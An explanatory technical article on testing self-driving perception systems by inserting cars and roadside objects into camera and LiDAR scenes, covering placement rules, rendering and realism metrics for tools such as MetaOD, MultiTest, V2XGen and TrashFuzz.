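# Fitness-guided object insertion for testing perception systems

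## What is tested: detectors, driving scenes and generated tests

Fitness-guided object insertion tests perception systems, the software a self-driving car or robot uses to work out what is around it. The tester adds an object, such as a car or a trash bin, to a driving scene and checks whether the software still finds everything correctly. A formula called the fitness function scores the result, and a search procedure uses that score to choose where the next object goes, so that the scenes become harder.

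Wang and Su's *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (2019) gives a simple example. Object detection software found several cars and a person on a bike in a photograph of a street with traffic. Wang and Su then pasted in one more vehicle, scaled to match the others, without covering any of these objects. The software no longer reported them.

### Detectors and their sensors

The program under test is a detector, which takes in sensor data and returns a box for each object it finds. A box in a camera image has a position, a width and a height in pixels. A box in 3D space has a position, a length, a width, a height and an orientation. According to *MultiTest* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), driving researchers usually reduce the orientation to a single angle, the heading. Each box also has a class, such as car or pedestrian, and a confidence between 0 and 1. Testers ignore boxes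 whose confidence is below some threshold, often 0.5. At that threshold, a car whose confidence drops from 0.52 to 0.48 changes from found to missing, even though the detector's output has barely changed.

Cameras record colour and texture in fine detail, which helps a detector tell a van from a bus, but they are poor at measuring depth. *SARFusion* (2026), a paper on combining sensors, lists distant, partly hidden and weakly textured objects as the hardest cases for camera-based detectors. LiDAR measures distance with laser beams and returns a point cloud, the set of 3D points where the beams hit something. Its depth measurements are accurate day and night, but the points become sparser with distance and carry little information about the type of object they belong to.

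The survey *All You Need for Object Detection* (Haeri Boroujeni, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) describes LiDAR as reliable in heavy rain, snow and fog in its text, but rates it poor in the same conditions in its comparison table. The table is probably the safer guide, since *SARFusion* also names bad weather as a cause of degraded LiDAR data.

Sensor fusion combines camera images with point clouds, and Gao and colleagues distinguish four ways of doing it. Early fusion converts the raw data into one format before detection starts. Deep fusion mixes the features that a neural network has computed from each sensor. Late fusion runs a separate branch for each sensor and merges their results. Weak fusion uses one sensor's data to narrow the search in the other's, for instance by extracting the wedge of point cloud behind a box in the camera image. Fusion makes inserting a car into a test scene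 more work, because the car has to appear in both the image and the point cloud, in the same place and with the same heading. Otherwise the detector receives mismatched data of a kind that real recordings rarely contain.

### What counts as a failure

The tester checks each box against the ground truth, the boxes a correct detector should return. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area or volume two boxes share divided by the area or volume they cover together. It is 0 for boxes that do not overlap and 1 for identical boxes.

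Seen from above, a car 4 metres long and 2 metres wide covers 8 square metres. If a detector gets the car's size right but places it 1 metre too far forward, the predicted and true boxes share 3 × 2 = 6 square metres and together cover 8 + 8 − 6 = 10, so the IoU is 0.6. If the 1-metre error is sideways instead, the boxes share 4 square metres and together cover 12, so the IoU is 0.33. With the usual threshold of 0.5, only the detection with the forward error counts as correct.

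In *nuScenes Revisited*, a retrospective on a dataset of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, Fong, Liong and colleagues (2025) object that IoU-based accuracy scores combine errors of location, size and orientation. In the example, a box in exactly the right place but turned by 90 degrees also gets an IoU of 0.33, and a box turned by 180 degrees, so that the car faces the wrong way, gets a perfect 1.

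Average precision (AP) summarises a detector's accuracy over a whole dataset. As the tester lowers the confidence cut-off, the detector finds a larger share of the real objects (recall), but usually a smaller share of its boxes is right (precision). AP is the mean precision at a fixed set of recall levels, forty of them under the rules of KITTI, a widely used driving dataset from 2012. Researchers often average AP over several classes and call the result mAP. In a comparison in *LiFi* (2026), a camera-only detector reached 0.278 mAP and a detector that fuses camera and LiDAR reached 0.529. The two detectors are different programs, so the LiDAR does not account for the whole gap, but the comparison gives some idea of how much a second sensor can help.

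AP does not separate one kind of mistake from another. Gao and colleagues count three:

- A missed object is a real object that no reported box overlaps at all.
- A false detection is a reported box that overlaps no real object.
- A localisation error is a box that does overlap a real object, but with an IoU of 0.5 or less.

The car that the detector placed 1 metre to the side is therefore a localisation error. So is a box that covers only a car's bumper, though it may be little better than no box for avoiding a collision. These definitions keep the count of missed objects on the low side. Wang and Su also allow for classification failures, such as labelling a person as a bird, but they found only missed objects and false detections when they checked about 800 of their error images by hand.

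### Why recorded scenes are not enough

A detector can be tested on recorded scenes that people have labelled, but most recorded driving is easy. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs at Waymo, the robotaxi company, for rare and difficult situations such as construction zones or furniture on the road. Automatic filters kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Human reviewers then kept about 30% of that, leaving 0.03% of the total. Night driving is also scarce. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026), which uses nuScenes as its reference for what is common, puts 88% of scenarios in daytime and treats night scenes as rare.

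Detectors do well on such data. The five that Gao and colleagues tested had AP scores between 89 and 91 (out of 100) on KITTI. However, Fong and colleagues observe that most papers using KITTI compare results only for cars at medium difficulty, so high scores are weaker evidence of good detection than they seem.

The Waymo mileage figure does not measure how many scenes in recorded test sets make detectors fail, though there may well be too few. Xu and colleagues were looking for situations that are hard to drive through, but a detector can also fail where driving is easy, as on the ordinary street in Wang and Su's example.

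Labelling new scenes is slow. An annotator has to specify the position, size and heading of every object in 3D, and a change of sensor or region often requires new labels, as Zhu, Wang and Feng point out in *Drones as Annotators* (2026). Their dataset, recorded at one intersection, has 6,145 frames and more than 400,000 boxes, which went through three rounds of review.

Good data on labelling time is scarce. One figure in use is 114 seconds per 3D box, which *Leveraging Pre-Trained 3D Object Detection Models For Fast Ground Truth Generation* (2018) derives from the 2,051 hours annotators spent on 64,595 objects in SUN RGB-D, an indoor dataset. The paper adds that KITTI's creators reported no labelling time. *The Why, When, and How to Use Active Learning* (2024) puts the time at around 30 seconds per box with a detector's help. For street scenes, *ToosiCubix* (2025) reports a direct measurement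 of about 70 seconds per vehicle on KITTI, with a method that uses only camera images. At that rate, 400,000 boxes would take nearly 7,800 hours. Annotators who label video can save some of this time by letting software fill in boxes between frames, as they did for nuScenes.

Inserting an object into a labelled scene avoids much of the manual labelling. The tester knows the new object's pose (its position and heading), so its bounding box does not have to be drawn by hand. The labels of the original scene, called the seed scene, still hold for everything the new object does not hide. A metamorphic relation, a rule about how the output should change when the input changes in a known way, can then replace a human labeller.

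### Search-based testing

Even when tests need no manual labelling, the tester still has to choose which ones to run. A single stretch of road allows a vast number of combinations of position, heading and car model, and the detector may handle most of them correctly. Search-based testing treats this choice as an optimisation problem. It needs candidate tests, a score for each and a rule for choosing the next candidate.

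*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) gives a formal definition with four parts: the system under test, the domain of possible tests, a fitness function that assigns each test one or more numbers, and an oracle that determines whether the system has failed. In the paper's example, a car has to keep to its lane. The fitness function returns the greatest distance between the car and the centre line during a drive, and the oracle reports a failure if that distance exceeds a set limit.

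The oracle alone would guide the search poorly, because it passes both a smooth drive and one in which the car nearly left the lane. The distance distinguishes the two, so the search can next try a test similar to the near failure. One simple rule is to make a small change to the best test so far, keep the change if the score rises and drop it otherwise. Random generation produces tests in the same way but ignores the score, so it is the natural baseline for judging whether the guidance helps.

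Guided generation can improve on random generation when failures cluster, because a bad result at one spot on the road then hints at problems nearby. If failures are scattered with no pattern, the score at one spot doesn't help predict the score at another, so guided generation does no better than random generation and requires extra bookkeeping.

### Two precursors

Two papers from 2017 and 2018 placed objects in images and mapped where detectors failed. Their results differ on whether the failures cluster.

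Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2017), in *Systematic Testing of Convolutional Neural Networks for Autonomous Driving*, built synthetic pictures of a car on a road. In their basic example, three numbers between 0 and 1 set how far to the right the car is, how far away it is, and the contrast of the image. The program shrinks the car towards the vanishing point as the distance grows. The researchers drew their samples from a Halton sequence, which leaves fewer gaps and clumps than random draws do. They generated 1,000 images with one country road and one Honda Civic and ran two detectors on them. SqueezeDet was mostly accurate and confident, but had a blind spot for cars in the middle of the road on the right. Yolo became less accurate as the car moved away and had a blind area on the far left.

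Blind spots of this kind are regions, which is the favourable case for a guided search, and Dreossi and colleagues proposed one. They would fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the detector's score at untried points and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. The next test is then the point u with the lowest value of

μ(u) − √β · σ(u)

where μ is the predicted score, σ is the uncertainty and β sets how strongly the search prefers unexplored ground. A low score here means a weak detection, so the search heads for places where the detector looks weak or where little is known. The paper reports no results for this guided version. And one car on one road is thin evidence about detectors in general, as the researchers acknowledge.

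Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut objects out of photographs and pasted them into other photographs, mostly of everyday scenes. In the example behind the title, they moved an elephant across a picture of a living room. In some positions the detector missed the elephant, and in one it reported a chair instead. Other objects that the elephant did not touch, such as a cup and a book, disappeared from the output or changed class.

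They then moved pasted objects across 29 images in steps of 5 pixels and compared the detections with those in the originals. With an overlap threshold of 0.5, the pasted object disturbed the original detections at 20.6% of positions. Some of these disturbances were due to occlusion, and when the researchers kept only the positions where the object covered none of the original boxes, the figure was 4.5%. That figure is only a rough estimate, because the paper's text applies the threshold to the average overlap across a whole image, while the table's caption applies it to single boxes.

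Failures at roughly one position in twenty-two are a lot for a plain scan with no optimisation. More than nine tries in ten still find nothing, so a useful score could avoid many wasted tries. But Rosenfeld and colleagues also saw confidence jump and predicted classes change after slight shifts in position, which looks much more like scattered failures than Dreossi's blind regions.

They offer several explanations for the effect at a distance. Detectors delete a box when a stronger box overlaps it, to avoid reporting one object twice. If the pasted object removes the stronger box, the weaker one can return, and such changes can spread across the image. Networks also use pixels that do not belong to the object they are classifying. One detector classified a partly visible cat as a zebra. Blanking everything outside the cat's box did not change the answer. Also blanking the pixels inside the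 box that were not part of the cat changed the answer to "cat", and adding random noise outside the box changed it to "dog".

The detector may be making errors because the test images are unnatural. They show unlikely combinations, such as an elephant in a living room, and pasting leaves hard edges that a photograph would not have. Rosenfeld and colleagues raise both concerns. To address the first, they copied objects within the same photograph, and the errors persisted. They did not settle whether the hard edges cause errors.

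### The steps of one generated test

Later methods for driving scenes add rules about where an object may be placed, render the object from a 3D model and use a score to select which scenes to keep. Gao and colleagues generate a test as follows.

1. The program takes a seed scene, consisting of a camera image, a point cloud and their labels, runs the detector on it and records the score.
2. It draws a 3D model of a car at random from a library and proposes a pose on the road.
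3. It rejects the pose if the car would collide with something already in the scene, and tries another.
4. It renders the car into the image and the point cloud, using the settings of the original sensors, and works out what hides what.
5. It adds the car's box to the ground truth. Any object that is now more than 90% hidden no longer counts in the evaluation.
6. It runs the detector on the new scene and scores the output.
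7. If the score beats the best so far, the new scene becomes the background for the next insertion. If not, the program discards it and tries again, with at most five attempts per car and three cars per scene in the main experiments.

The oracle still has to check the surviving scenes, because the score can rise without a failure, for example when one car's IoU drops from 0.9 to 0.7.

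## Where an inserted object is allowed to stand

A search can only find failures at poses that the test generator allows. If the generator allows cars to stand on a sidewalk or float above the road, the detector's failures on those cars are hard to interpret. But limits that are too strict keep the search from reaching some of the places where real cars stand.

### Finding the road in a point cloud

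In MultiTest, the tool by Gao and colleagues, a pose consists of four numbers: the x, y and z coordinates relative to the LiDAR and a heading angle. An inserted car has to rest on the ground, so its height z follows from x and y. To calculate z, the program needs the road points from the seed scene's point cloud.

Some earlier tools fit a flat plane to the point cloud to find the road. A common method, RANSAC, draws a few points at random, computes the plane through them and counts how many points in the cloud lie within a set tolerance of it. After many draws, it keeps the plane with the highest count and treats every point within the tolerance as road.

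Gao and colleagues object that this method accepts sidewalks and median strips. A sidewalk is also flat, runs parallel to the road and may be only 12 centimetres higher, so with a tolerance of 20 centimetres the program classifies it as road. A tolerance of 5 centimetres would exclude the sidewalk but could also exclude part of the road, because real roads are not quite flat. A road that slopes by 2% towards the edge for drainage drops 10 centimetres over 5 metres.

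MultiTest instead uses CENet, a neural network that assigns a class, such as road, to each LiDAR point. MultiTest joins the road points into a mesh, a surface of small triangles that also covers the gaps between the LiDAR's scan lines. It then samples positions and headings from the mesh. This works even at intersections, where the road has an irregular outline, but it depends on CENet's labels, so MultiTest can place cars on a driveway that CENet mistakes for road.

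Next comes the collision check. The program puts the smallest 3D box that fits around the new car at the proposed pose and rejects the pose if the box contains points from other objects in the scene. (The road's own points presumably don't count, since otherwise every car would collide with the road.)

LiDAR returns no points from behind an obstacle, so the space behind a parked truck can look empty even when another car stands there. A check based on points alone would let the program insert a second car in the same place. Also comparing the inserted car's bounding box with the scene's labelled boxes would prevent this if the annotators labelled the hidden car.

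The check can also be too strict, because boxes outline cars only coarsely and may overlap at a corner where the cars themselves do not touch. *PhysInsert* (2026), a paper on inserting objects into 3D scenes, uses a looser standard. Its grading instructions allow contact and slight embedding between an object and its support, such as a cup on a coaster, but penalise severe penetration. The strict check does little harm for cars in traffic, since they rarely touch anything but the road.

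In MultiTest, each rejected pose uses up one of the five attempts for that car. If half of the sampled poses are collision-free, the chance that all five attempts collide is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. On a crowded street where only a fifth are collision-free, the chance is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

Gao and colleagues tested MultiTest with different numbers of inserted cars, using 50 seed scenes and up to ten attempts per car. Averaged over the five detectors, it succeeded in 82% of the scenes with one inserted car, 49% with three and 22% with six. They attribute the decline to the scarcity of free space on busy streets. That is probably only part of the reason, because MultiTest also discards a car if the score does not rise. The detector does not affect how much of the road is free, yet the success rate with one car ranged from 70% to 92% depending on the detector.

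To find out what the pose generator contributes, they replaced it with one that picks poses without constraints. They compared the generated point clouds with real ones using the Fréchet range distance, which measures how much two sets of point clouds differ in the features a neural network computes from them. Lower values mean the generated data is closer to real data.

| How the car was produced | Point clouds, unconstrained poses | Point clouds, MultiTest poses | Images, unconstrained poses | Images, MultiTest poses |
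|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered from a 3D model | 111.14 | 88.87 | 91.34 | 86.89 |
| Copied from another recording | 148.24 | 115.62 | 106.13 | 107.62 |

The pose generator reduced the distance for point clouds by 20% with rendered cars and by 22% with copied ones. The corresponding measure for images improved by only 5% with rendered cars and got slightly worse with copied ones. Perhaps a network's summary of a whole photograph barely changes when one car is beside the road instead of on it. If so, a good image score is weak evidence that the cars are in sensible places.

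### Placement in a flat image

Wang and Su's tool, MetaOD, works only with photographs. It defines a position as the pixel coordinates of the pasted object's centre and has no road surface to place the object on.

The main rule is that the new object may not overlap any object already in the photograph. If it does, MetaOD discards the image and picks another position. This makes the picture more plausible, and the test also depends on it. If nothing covers the original objects, the detector should still find all of them, so any that disappear from its output point to an error.

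MetaOD chooses which object to insert based on what is already in the image. Wang and Su ran a segmentation program on 1,000 photographs from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, and cut out 5,843 objects in 79 classes. Many of the cut-outs were small or incomplete, so they kept only the largest 10% in each class. That left about 580 objects, an average of roughly seven per class.

Given a photograph of birds, MetaOD inserts another bird. This rules out combinations such as the elephant in the living room that Rosenfeld and colleagues used. To choose the bird, MetaOD computes an image hash for each bird in the photograph, a short code that is similar for images with similar pixels. It averages these codes and picks the stored bird whose code is closest to the average. But Wang and Su acknowledge that a hash compares pixels rather than meaning, so MetaOD could well paste a car seen from behind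 among cars seen from the side.

Finally, MetaOD scales the new object to the average size of the objects of its class in the photograph. It does not rotate or blur the object. The scaling works well if those objects are all at about the same distance from the camera, but on a street they often aren't.

Suppose a camera with a focal length of 700 pixels photographs two cars, each 1.8 metres wide, at distances of 10 and 50 metres. The width of a car in the image is

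700 × 1.8 / distance

which gives 126 pixels for the near car and 25 for the far one. MetaOD would make the new car about 76 pixels wide, the correct width for a car roughly 17 metres away. If the camera is 1.65 metres above a flat road, the wheels of a car at that distance should appear about 70 pixels below the horizon. MetaOD has no depth information and does not calculate this. It may paste the new car next to the far one, where the wheels should be 23 pixels below the horizon and the car would look three times too wide. It may also paste it above the horizon, which produces the "car hanging in the air" that Gao and colleagues criticise.

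In return, MetaOD needs no LiDAR data or camera settings, and it works on photographs of any subject, including those where a rule about roads would not apply, such as photographs of birds.

### Poses that several vehicles must agree on

Some driving systems use V2X (vehicle-to-everything) communication to combine data from several vehicles, so that one can help another detect a car hidden behind a truck. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (Guo, Gao and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) presents V2XGen, a tool that inserts cars into the point clouds of all the vehicles at once.

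V2XGen describes each location in a shared world coordinate system and converts it for every vehicle v:

p_v = T_v · p_world

Here p_world is the location in the shared system, T_v is a matrix that encodes vehicle v's position and heading, and p_v is the same location measured from that vehicle. The inserted car therefore has one location in the world, and the program can work out how it should look from each vehicle.

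A permitted location has to meet three conditions:

- It lies on the road in every vehicle's view.
- The new car's box overlaps no other object's box in any view.
- For at least one of the helping vehicles, less than 90% of the new car is hidden.

The vehicle that receives the help need not see the new car at all, since detecting hidden objects is the purpose of the cooperation.

Extra viewpoints make the collision check more reliable, because one vehicle may see a car that another cannot. But they may also shrink the permitted area. If every vehicle has to see road at the chosen point, objects cannot be placed on stretches that only one vehicle can see, which are where cooperation would help most.

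The method also needs accurate vehicle positions and headings. A heading error of 1 degree moves a point 50 metres away by 0.87 metres, enough to make a free spot in one view overlap a parked car in another. Guo and colleagues point out that real V2X systems only estimate vehicle positions, and that one of their two datasets, V2V4Real, contains positioning errors.

After generating a scene, V2XGen also discards it if no vehicle's detector, working on its own, finds the inserted car. This check is meant to remove unrealistic data, but it also removes scenes with realistic cars that no vehicle detects alone, which may include some of the most interesting tests.

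V2XGen can also move or turn cars already in the scene, under looser rules. A moved car may end up anywhere on the road, and it may face the wrong way because the program does not check the direction of traffic. Guo and colleagues attribute this to a lack of lane-level data, though they also list high-definition maps of all routes among the contents of V2V4Real.

A turned car is rotated by 5 to 30 degrees, a range meant to cover skewed parking, aggressive lane changes and skidding. At 30 degrees, a car 4 metres long and 2 metres wide takes up 3.7 metres across the road, which is wider than many lanes. Guo and colleagues concede that some of these scenes may be physically implausible.

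### Rules from street regulations

A road surface is a reasonable guide to where cars can be, but not to where trash bins or trees can be. *Are Existing Road Design Guidelines Suitable for Autonomous Vehicles?* (Sun, Poskitt and Sun, 2024) takes its placement rules from official documents instead. Its tool, TrashFuzz, places bins, benches, trees and other roadside objects in a simulated street. It records each object's type, rotation, and distance ahead and to the right of the vehicle's starting point. In one example, a bench stands 25.04 metres ahead and 2.63 metres to the right, rotated by 25.78 degrees.

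There are twelve rules. Three come from the code of practice for works on public streets issued by Singapore's Land Transport Authority, and five come from the tree guidelines of the country's National Parks Board. The other four concern trash bins and draw mainly on guidelines from three waste companies. Examples are:

- Trees must be at least 3 metres from a lamp post.
- Trash bins must be at least 0.5 metres from each other and from objects such as mailboxes, walls and vehicles.
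- The wheels and handles of a bin must face away from the road.

Sun and colleagues translated each rule into a formula that a program can check. The rule for lamp posts is dis(tree, lamp) > 3, where dis is the distance in metres.

They then tested how often random placement satisfies the rules by generating 10,000 scenarios with a fixed number of objects, placed at random in an area of 150 by 60 metres in front of the vehicle. With one object, 56.0% of the scenarios were valid. If each object independently has a 56% chance of being in a permitted place, the share of valid scenarios with n objects should be 0.56ⁿ.

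| Number of objects | Valid scenarios | 0.56ⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.0% | 56.0% |
| 2 | 32.0% | 31.4% |
| 3 | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| 4 | 10.1% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 5.5% |
| 6 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 7 | 1.6% | 1.7% |

The formula is off by at most 0.6 percentage points. Validity therefore falls roughly geometrically, by slightly less than half with each added object. This makes sense because most of the rules relate an object to the street rather than to other inserted objects.

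The main exception is the minimum distance between bins, which hardly matters here. Even with seven objects, 99.95% of the random scenarios satisfied it, because objects scattered over 9,000 square metres are rarely within half a metre of each other. On a short stretch of sidewalk, objects would more often be too close together, and the share of valid scenarios would fall faster than 0.56ⁿ.

Most of the invalid scenarios break rules about the road. Of the scenarios with one inserted object, 79.9% satisfied the rule against placing objects on the road, 77.7% satisfied the rules on how far fixed objects must be from it, and 91.1% satisfied the rules on trees. A single bad position often breaks several rules. If the rules failed independently, about 43% of these scenarios would satisfy them all, but Sun and colleagues measured 56.0%.

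One rule seems to have no effect at all. It forbids any object between a trash bin and the road, and every random scenario satisfied it. The formula requires that

dis(obj, road) + dis(bin, obj) > dis(bin, road)

If these are distances between points, the formula holds for any object that is not exactly on the shortest line from the bin to the road. Suppose a bin is 4 metres from the road and a bench is halfway between them, 10 centimetres off the line. The two distances on the left side of the formula add up to 4.0025 metres, so the bench passes, although an observer would say it is between the bin and the road. A formula can permit things that the guideline behind it does not, and a pass rate of 100% is a reason to check for this.

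All of TrashFuzz's scenarios were valid because the program discards every change that breaks a rule. The random scenarios are a weak baseline because Sun and colleagues allowed objects to be placed anywhere in a large rectangle that includes the road. A random generator confined to the roadside would have produced many more valid scenarios.

### Three ways to enforce the rules

The simplest approach is to generate candidates freely and discard the invalid ones. It works for any rule that a program can check, and checking a few distances takes far less time than running a detector or a driving simulation.

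The number of placements needed depends on what the program discards. With seven objects, a generator that discards the whole scene when any object breaks a rule needs about 62 scenes for each valid one (1 / 0.016), or more than 430 placements. If it places one object at a time and redraws only the one that breaks a rule, it needs about 7 / 0.56 = 12.5 placements, so the geometric fall in validity no longer matters much. MultiTest adds its cars one at a time, and TrashFuzz changes one object at a time.

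Discarding invalid positions can also trap a search that moves objects in small steps. The search cannot move a bin from the left sidewalk to the right sidewalk if every position on the road between them is invalid. It needs occasional large jumps or several starting points.

A second approach is to sample only from valid poses. MultiTest does this in part, since it takes positions from the road mesh and then only has to check for collisions. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a test of how driving models react to sudden hazards, goes further and calculates the position directly. It places a person or a car on the path the vehicle drove in the recording, at the point where the front bumper was 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds later. At 50 km/h, that is between 7 and 28 metres ahead. Because the vehicle drove there, the method does not need to search for the road.

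But a recorded path does not guarantee free space. The car in front may now occupy the spot that the vehicle reaches in 2 seconds, so a generator that samples points from the path still needs a collision check. Direct sampling also becomes difficult when there are many rules. Picking a random point on a path is easy, but writing a procedure that directly produces street scenes satisfying twelve rules is much harder.

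The third approach is to allow violations but subtract a penalty from the score:

adjusted score = score − λ · violation

The violation could be how many metres too close a tree is to a lamp post, and λ sets how many points the score loses per metre. A search can then pass through invalid positions to reach valid ones, so it could move the bin across the road. But it may also stay at an invalid position. With λ = 1, a tree 0.3 metres too close to the lamp post loses 0.3 points, and if its position raises the score by 0.4, the invalid scene still ranks higher. A larger λ makes this less likely, but the penalty may then outweigh the part of the score that reflects the detector's behaviour. The program also runs the detector on scenes that nobody can use.

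MetaOD, MultiTest, V2XGen and TrashFuzz all discard invalid candidates rather than penalizing invalid placement in their scores. Discarding seems the better choice for placement because the rules take little compute to check and the tester wants every reported failure to come from a valid scene.

### What placement rules cannot settle

A rule separates permitted scenes from forbidden ones, but a permitted scene can still be very improbable. Seven bins in a circle around a bench may satisfy every distance rule, but they are much rarer than seven bins in a row outside a block of flats. Sun and colleagues calculate that ten permitted places, each with one of ten kinds of objects, allow 10¹⁰ combinations. The rules do not rank these combinations, so a failure in a valid scene shows that the failure is possible, but not how often a vehicle would meet it.

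The rules also apply only to a particular place and type of object. Sun and colleagues take official placement rules from Singapore but test whether the vehicle obeys Chinese traffic laws, and a bin placed legally on a Singapore street may not be legal on a Chinese one. Even within Singapore, the Land Transport Authority's *requirements for street work proposals* include separate guidelines for skips, the large open containers used for building waste, which a rule for household bins does not cover.

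People also break the rules by leaving bins on the road after collection, and boxes fall off trucks. Some people may leave objects there on purpose. Qi Alfred Chen, a computer scientist at UC Irvine, told the university's Brian Bell that a box, bicycle or traffic cone may be enough to make a driverless vehicle stop dangerously in the middle of the street. Chen said the vehicle cannot tell whether someone left the object there by accident or as an attack.

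TrashFuzz never tests a bin in the middle of a lane because its rules forbid placing one there, but a vehicle still has to handle such a bin safely. The restriction suits Sun and colleagues' question of whether streets that follow the guidelines can confuse a vehicle. A tester who wants to know whether the vehicle is safe on real streets also needs scenes with common violations, and should count failures in those scenes separately from failures in scenes that follow the rules.

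## Rendering the object into camera and LiDAR data

Once the generator has a valid pose, it must produce the data each sensor would have recorded if the car had been there. MultiTest uses a virtual LiDAR and camera with the same settings as the sensors that recorded the seed scene. Its cars come from ShapeNet, a public library of 3D models. Gao and colleagues started with 3,483 car models, removed damaged files and unusual vehicles such as racing cars, and kept 1,674.

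### The point cloud

MultiTest imitates the LiDAR's laser beams with ray casting. It creates one ray for each beam direction and calculates where the ray first hits the surface of the 3D model. The resulting point is

p = s + r · d

where s is the position of the sensor, d is the direction of the ray (a vector of length 1) and r is the distance to the first surface. Rays that miss the car add no points.

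The number of LiDAR points on an object falls with the square of its distance from the sensor. Suppose neighbouring rays are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees vertically, and the back of a car is 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high. At 10 metres about 1,100 rays hit it, but at 50 metres only about 45 do.

A real LiDAR gets no signal back from some beams because the reflected light is too weak, and its distance measurements are slightly off. MultiTest therefore removes a small random share of the points and adds Gaussian noise, small random errors that follow a bell curve.

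The program also has to delete the background points that the new car hides, because otherwise the LiDAR beams would seem to have passed through the car. The hidden points can extend far behind it. Suppose the LiDAR is 1.73 metres above the road and the car is 1.5 metres high, with its far end 14 metres away. A beam that just clears the roof drops 0.23 metres over those 14 metres, so it reaches the road after 14 × 1.73 / 0.23 = 105 metres. The car therefore hides about 90 metres of road behind it.

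The inserted car may also be behind another object. MultiTest processes objects in order of their distance from the LiDAR, so it can remove the inserted car's points that are hidden by a nearer van.

### The camera image

The pose is in LiDAR coordinates, so MultiTest first converts it into camera coordinates, much as V2XGen converts locations between vehicles:

p_camera = T · p_LiDAR

Calibrating the two sensors gives the matrix T. In KITTI, the LiDAR's axes point forward, left and up, while the camera's point right, down and forward. If both sensors were in the same place, a point 10 metres ahead, 2 metres to the right and 1 metre down would have the LiDAR coordinates (10, −2, −1) and the camera coordinates (2, 1, 10). With a focal length of 700 pixels, the point appears 700 × 2 / 10 = 140 pixels to the right of the image centre and 70 pixels below it.

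Blender, an open-source 3D graphics program, renders the car from this position. The car automatically has the right size and perspective, so MultiTest does not need a scaling rule like MetaOD's. The smallest rectangle around the rendered car becomes its ground-truth box in the image.

A neural network called S²CRNet then adjusts the car's colours to match the photograph. This helps when, for example, a brightly lit model is placed in a street under an overcast sky. But the network changes only the car, so it can't add a shadow to the road.

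Finally, the program has to determine which pixels the car covers. Gao and colleagues compare the distances from the camera to the centre of each object and let the new car cover only objects whose centres are farther away. This can go wrong with long vehicles. Suppose lanes are 3.5 metres wide and a truck in the next lane extends from 8 to 24 metres ahead of the camera. The inserted car is 14 metres ahead, one lane beyond the truck. The truck blocks the view of the car's centre, but the truck's centre is 16.4 metres from the camera and the car's is 15.7, so a program that compares centres would paint the car over the truck. Comparing the distance at each pixel would avoid this, but would require a depth value for every pixel of the original photograph.

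### Why copied cars do not match

A simpler method is to cut a car out of another recording and paste it into the seed scene. The pixels and LiDAR points are then real, but they were recorded with the car in its old pose. The program can rotate the points in 3D, although they cover only the sides of the car that the LiDAR scanned. It can't rotate the car in the image, so if the cut-out shows the car from behind and the new pose requires a side view, the car faces one way in the image and another in the point cloud.

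Distance causes a similar problem. A car recorded at 10 metres and moved to 50 metres has about 25 times as many points as it should, unless the program thins them out.

The mismatch matters only for a fusion detector, which may miss the car because the two kinds of data conflict.

### Three measures of realism

Gao and colleagues measure the realism of images with the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A neural network trained on photographs, Inception-v3, turns each image into a list of numbers called features. FID compares the features of real and generated images:

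FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

The vectors μ_r and μ_g are the average features of the real and generated images. The matrices Σ_r and Σ_g describe how the features vary, individually and together, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. With only one feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference of the averages plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. A lower FID is better. For example, if the real images have an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and the generated ones have 5 and 2, the FID is 4 + 1 = 5.

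The Fréchet range distance (FRD) is the point cloud score from the comparison of pose generators. It applies the same formula to features from RangeNet++, a network that labels LiDAR points.

Neither score measures whether the camera and LiDAR data agree, so Gao and colleagues introduce modality consistency. For each inserted car, they draw the smallest box around its LiDAR points, project this box onto the image and calculate its IoU with the car's box in the image. Modality consistency is the average IoU over all inserted cars, and higher is better.

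If both boxes are 100 pixels wide and equally high, but one is shifted 10 pixels sideways, the IoU is 90 / 110 = 0.82. For a distant car only 25 pixels wide, the same shift gives 15 / 35 = 0.43. IoU does not reveal every conflict, because a car facing forwards in the image and backwards in the point cloud can have the same box in both.

### How MultiTest scored

Gao and colleagues generated scenes from 200 pairs of images and point clouds in KITTI. They compared MultiTest with copied cars and with a combination of two single-sensor tools, MetaOD for the images and TauLiM for the point clouds.

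| Method | FID | FRD | Modality consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiTest | 86.89 | 88.87 | 0.82 |
| Copied cars in MultiTest's poses | 107.62 | 115.62 | 0.30 |
| MetaOD and TauLiM combined | 65.57 | 133.61 | 0.01 |

With the same pose generator, rendering the cars instead of copying them lowered FID by 19% and FRD by 23%. The clearest gain was in consistency, which rose from 0.30 to 0.82.

The combined tools had the best image score but almost no agreement between the sensors. This would be expected if each tool places the car independently. A fusion detector would then receive an image with the car in one place and LiDAR points with the car in another.

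MetaOD may have a better FID simply because it changes less of each image. It inserts one object per image, while MultiTest inserts up to three. With a single insertion, MultiTest's FID was 62.53.

These image scores are also uncertain because FID depends on the number of images, N. *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (2019) shows that the score changes linearly with 1/N, with a slope that differs between image generators. Two generators can therefore swap ranks when N changes. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) gives examples in which the estimated scores usually put two generators in the wrong order, and proves that no unbiased estimator of FID exists.

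Two hundred images is a small sample for this purpose, because Inception-v3 normally provides 2,048 features, which makes each Σ a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) offers a way to remove much of the bias, but its most rigorous version first needs a pilot sample proportional in size to the number of features, so it probably wouldn't help much with 200 images. Modality consistency does not have this problem because it is a plain average over the inserted cars.

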